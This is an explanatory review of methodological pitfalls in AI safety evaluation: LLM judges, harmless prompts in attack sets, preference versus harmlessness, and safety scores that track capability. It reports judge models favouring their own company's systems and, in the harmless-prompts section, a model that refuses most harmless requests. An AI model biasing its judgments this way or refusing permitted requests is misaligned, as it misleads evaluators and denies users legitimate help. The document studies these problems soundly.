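Evaluators without human labels often repeat a comparison with a judge from another company. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested how much this helps in a preregistered study, which fixed its hypotheses before collecting the main data. Five judges compared pairs of responses from nine systems in 4,000 general chats where users had already voted for the better response. The study therefore concerns preference in ordinary conversation, not safety.

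For the 23 pairs of systems where the human votes showed a significant preference, the last column of the table gives the number of each judge's significant results that matched those votes.

| Judge | Tau with the human ranking | Significant results that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
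| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67. They had planned to use six judges but dropped one after seeing some of the results, citing a hosting problem.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they got wrong, so using both was no better than using either alone. When Han and Kim required one of them to agree with GPT-6 Luna, seven of the eight results were right, but the other 15 pairs had no result. A second judge can filter out a bad judge's mistakes, but without human labels the evaluator can't tell whether two judges agree because they are right or because they share a bias.

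Three of the judges, including Claude Opus 5.5, favoured systems from their own company more than the human voters did, while GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's systems. More verdicts from a judge biased in this way make its ranking more stable but not more accurate.

### When a biased judge still gets the order right

Some researchers argue that a judge can be wrong about many responses and still rank the models correctly. Errors that affect every model equally tend to cancel out in a comparison. As a judge, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed only weakly with individual votes (a Cohen's kappa of 0.27) but ranked the models in nearly the same order as the voters did.

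This works if the judge is better than chance and has the same true and false positive rates for every model. The measured gap between two models is then smaller than the true gap but in the same direction, and the same holds for a change in one model's safety. Random error can still reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

If the judge is stricter with one model but J is the same for both, the expected order can still be correct. Suppose the model that the judge flags more often is really the safer one. It will come out ahead only if

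true gap > difference in FPR / J

In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the FPRs differ by 14 points and J is 0.60, so the second model would have to be more than 23 points safer than the first to rank ahead of it. When models rarely fail, the required gap may be impossible. If the FPRs are 1% and 6% and J is 0.8, the second model would have to be more than six points safer, which it can't be if the first fails only 5% of the time.

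A biased judge is good enough when the true differences between models are large, as they probably were between DeepSeek V3 and the safest models in Zhang's study. It may also be good enough for comparing two versions of one model that write similarly. It is least trustworthy for choosing between two fairly safe models from different companies. In all these cases, the evaluator needs some labelled responses from each model to measure how much the judge's errors differ between models.

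### Prompts whose answers would harm nobody

Even a judge that correctly identifies every fulfilled request will give misleading results if some of the requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in 160 prompts from an earlier study. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly asked for an answer that would violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The earlier study had reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in this category, over 80% of the time.

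Harmless prompts can reverse a comparison. Suppose a test has 300 prompts, 60 of them harmless, and two invented models, R and S, respond as follows.

| | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled, out of 240 | 12 | 24 |
| Harmless requests fulfilled, out of 60 | 60 | 12 |
| Measured failure rate | 24% | 12% |

Model S fulfils twice as many harmful requests as model R, but its measured failure rate is half of R's because it refuses most harmless requests. The two failure rates differ by 3.9 standard errors. An evaluator who kept only the prompts that best separate these models would keep the harmless ones.

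The remedy is to have people who know the policy read every prompt before the test and decide whether a full answer would violate it. Prompts that could be answered in full without violating the policy can go into the over-refusal test.

### Preferred responses and safe responses

People may prefer one response to another for reasons that have little to do with safety. Elhassan and colleagues collected 26,804 pairwise choices from more than 736 clinicians. The table shows five of the 12 models for which they published both a preference score and a failure rate for harmlessness.

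| Model | Rank by preference | Harmlessness failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1 | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3 | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 15.7% |

The most preferred model also had the highest failure rate. Across all 12 models, the rankings by preference and by failure rate were practically unrelated (tau of about 0.08). Part of the mismatch could come from differences in the questions each model received. Some models had to interpret medical images, which was much harder.

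The individual choices avoid this problem because the same clinician rated both responses to the same question. In about 5,200 comparisons, clinicians chose the response they rated less harmless only 4.0% of the time, and in another 42% they rated the two responses equally harmless. Nearly half of their choices therefore didn't favour the more harmless response.

Elhassan and colleagues also found that the length, clarity and completeness of responses predicted the choices slightly better than ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did (a pseudo-R² of 0.59 against 0.55, where higher is better). The two sets of features overlap a lot, since using all the features together gave only 0.73. Completeness can also matter for safety in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign may hurt a patient. This is good evidence that preference mixes safety with other qualities, but not that clinicians care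 more about style. If two models are equally harmless and one writes clearer answers, a preference score could still separate them significantly.

### Safety scores that follow ability

A model can also get a better safety score because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that best captures the differences between the models. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the score on each safety benchmark, where higher always meant safer.

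| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Social bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| HarmBench with human-written attacks | Harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

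Ren and colleagues found that about half of the benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. A developer could train a larger model, improve its ETHICS score by a significant and repeatable amount, and claim a safety improvement without having done any safety work.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because a model that knows more may be safer in some ways. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark valid. The estimates are also imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.31 is compatible with no relationship.

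The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. Ren and colleagues tested calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on yes-or-no questions the first gets a better Brier score (0.09 versus 0.24, where lower is better) because it is more accurate.

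On MMLU, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Root mean squared calibration error, which compares a model's confidence only with how often it is right at that confidence, had a correlation of 0.20. It would give both models in the example a perfect score of 0.

Later studies suggest that safety scores wouldn't reflect a single quality even if the effect of capability were removed. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, argues that if one trait determines the results, a single dimension should account for which prompts the models pass and fail. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) makes a similar comparison between 56 whole benchmarks. It found that benchmarks for the same safety concept did not consistently rank models alike, unlike benchmarks for the same kind of capability. The paper doesn't attribute this disagreement to poor design,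 because a concept such as fairness may have several parts. Safety benchmarks may also disagree because of the trade-off that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reached a similar result for agents. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, so the paper doesn't claim that they share an underlying safety trait. It also found that two agent benchmarks seemed to trade off against each other in a small group of models, but the trade-off disappeared in a group of 18. Most safety comparisons cover fewer than 18 models. With six models, even a rank correlation of 0.8 between a safety metric and capability isn't significant at the 5% level, so an evaluator has to test more models or use correlations from larger studies.
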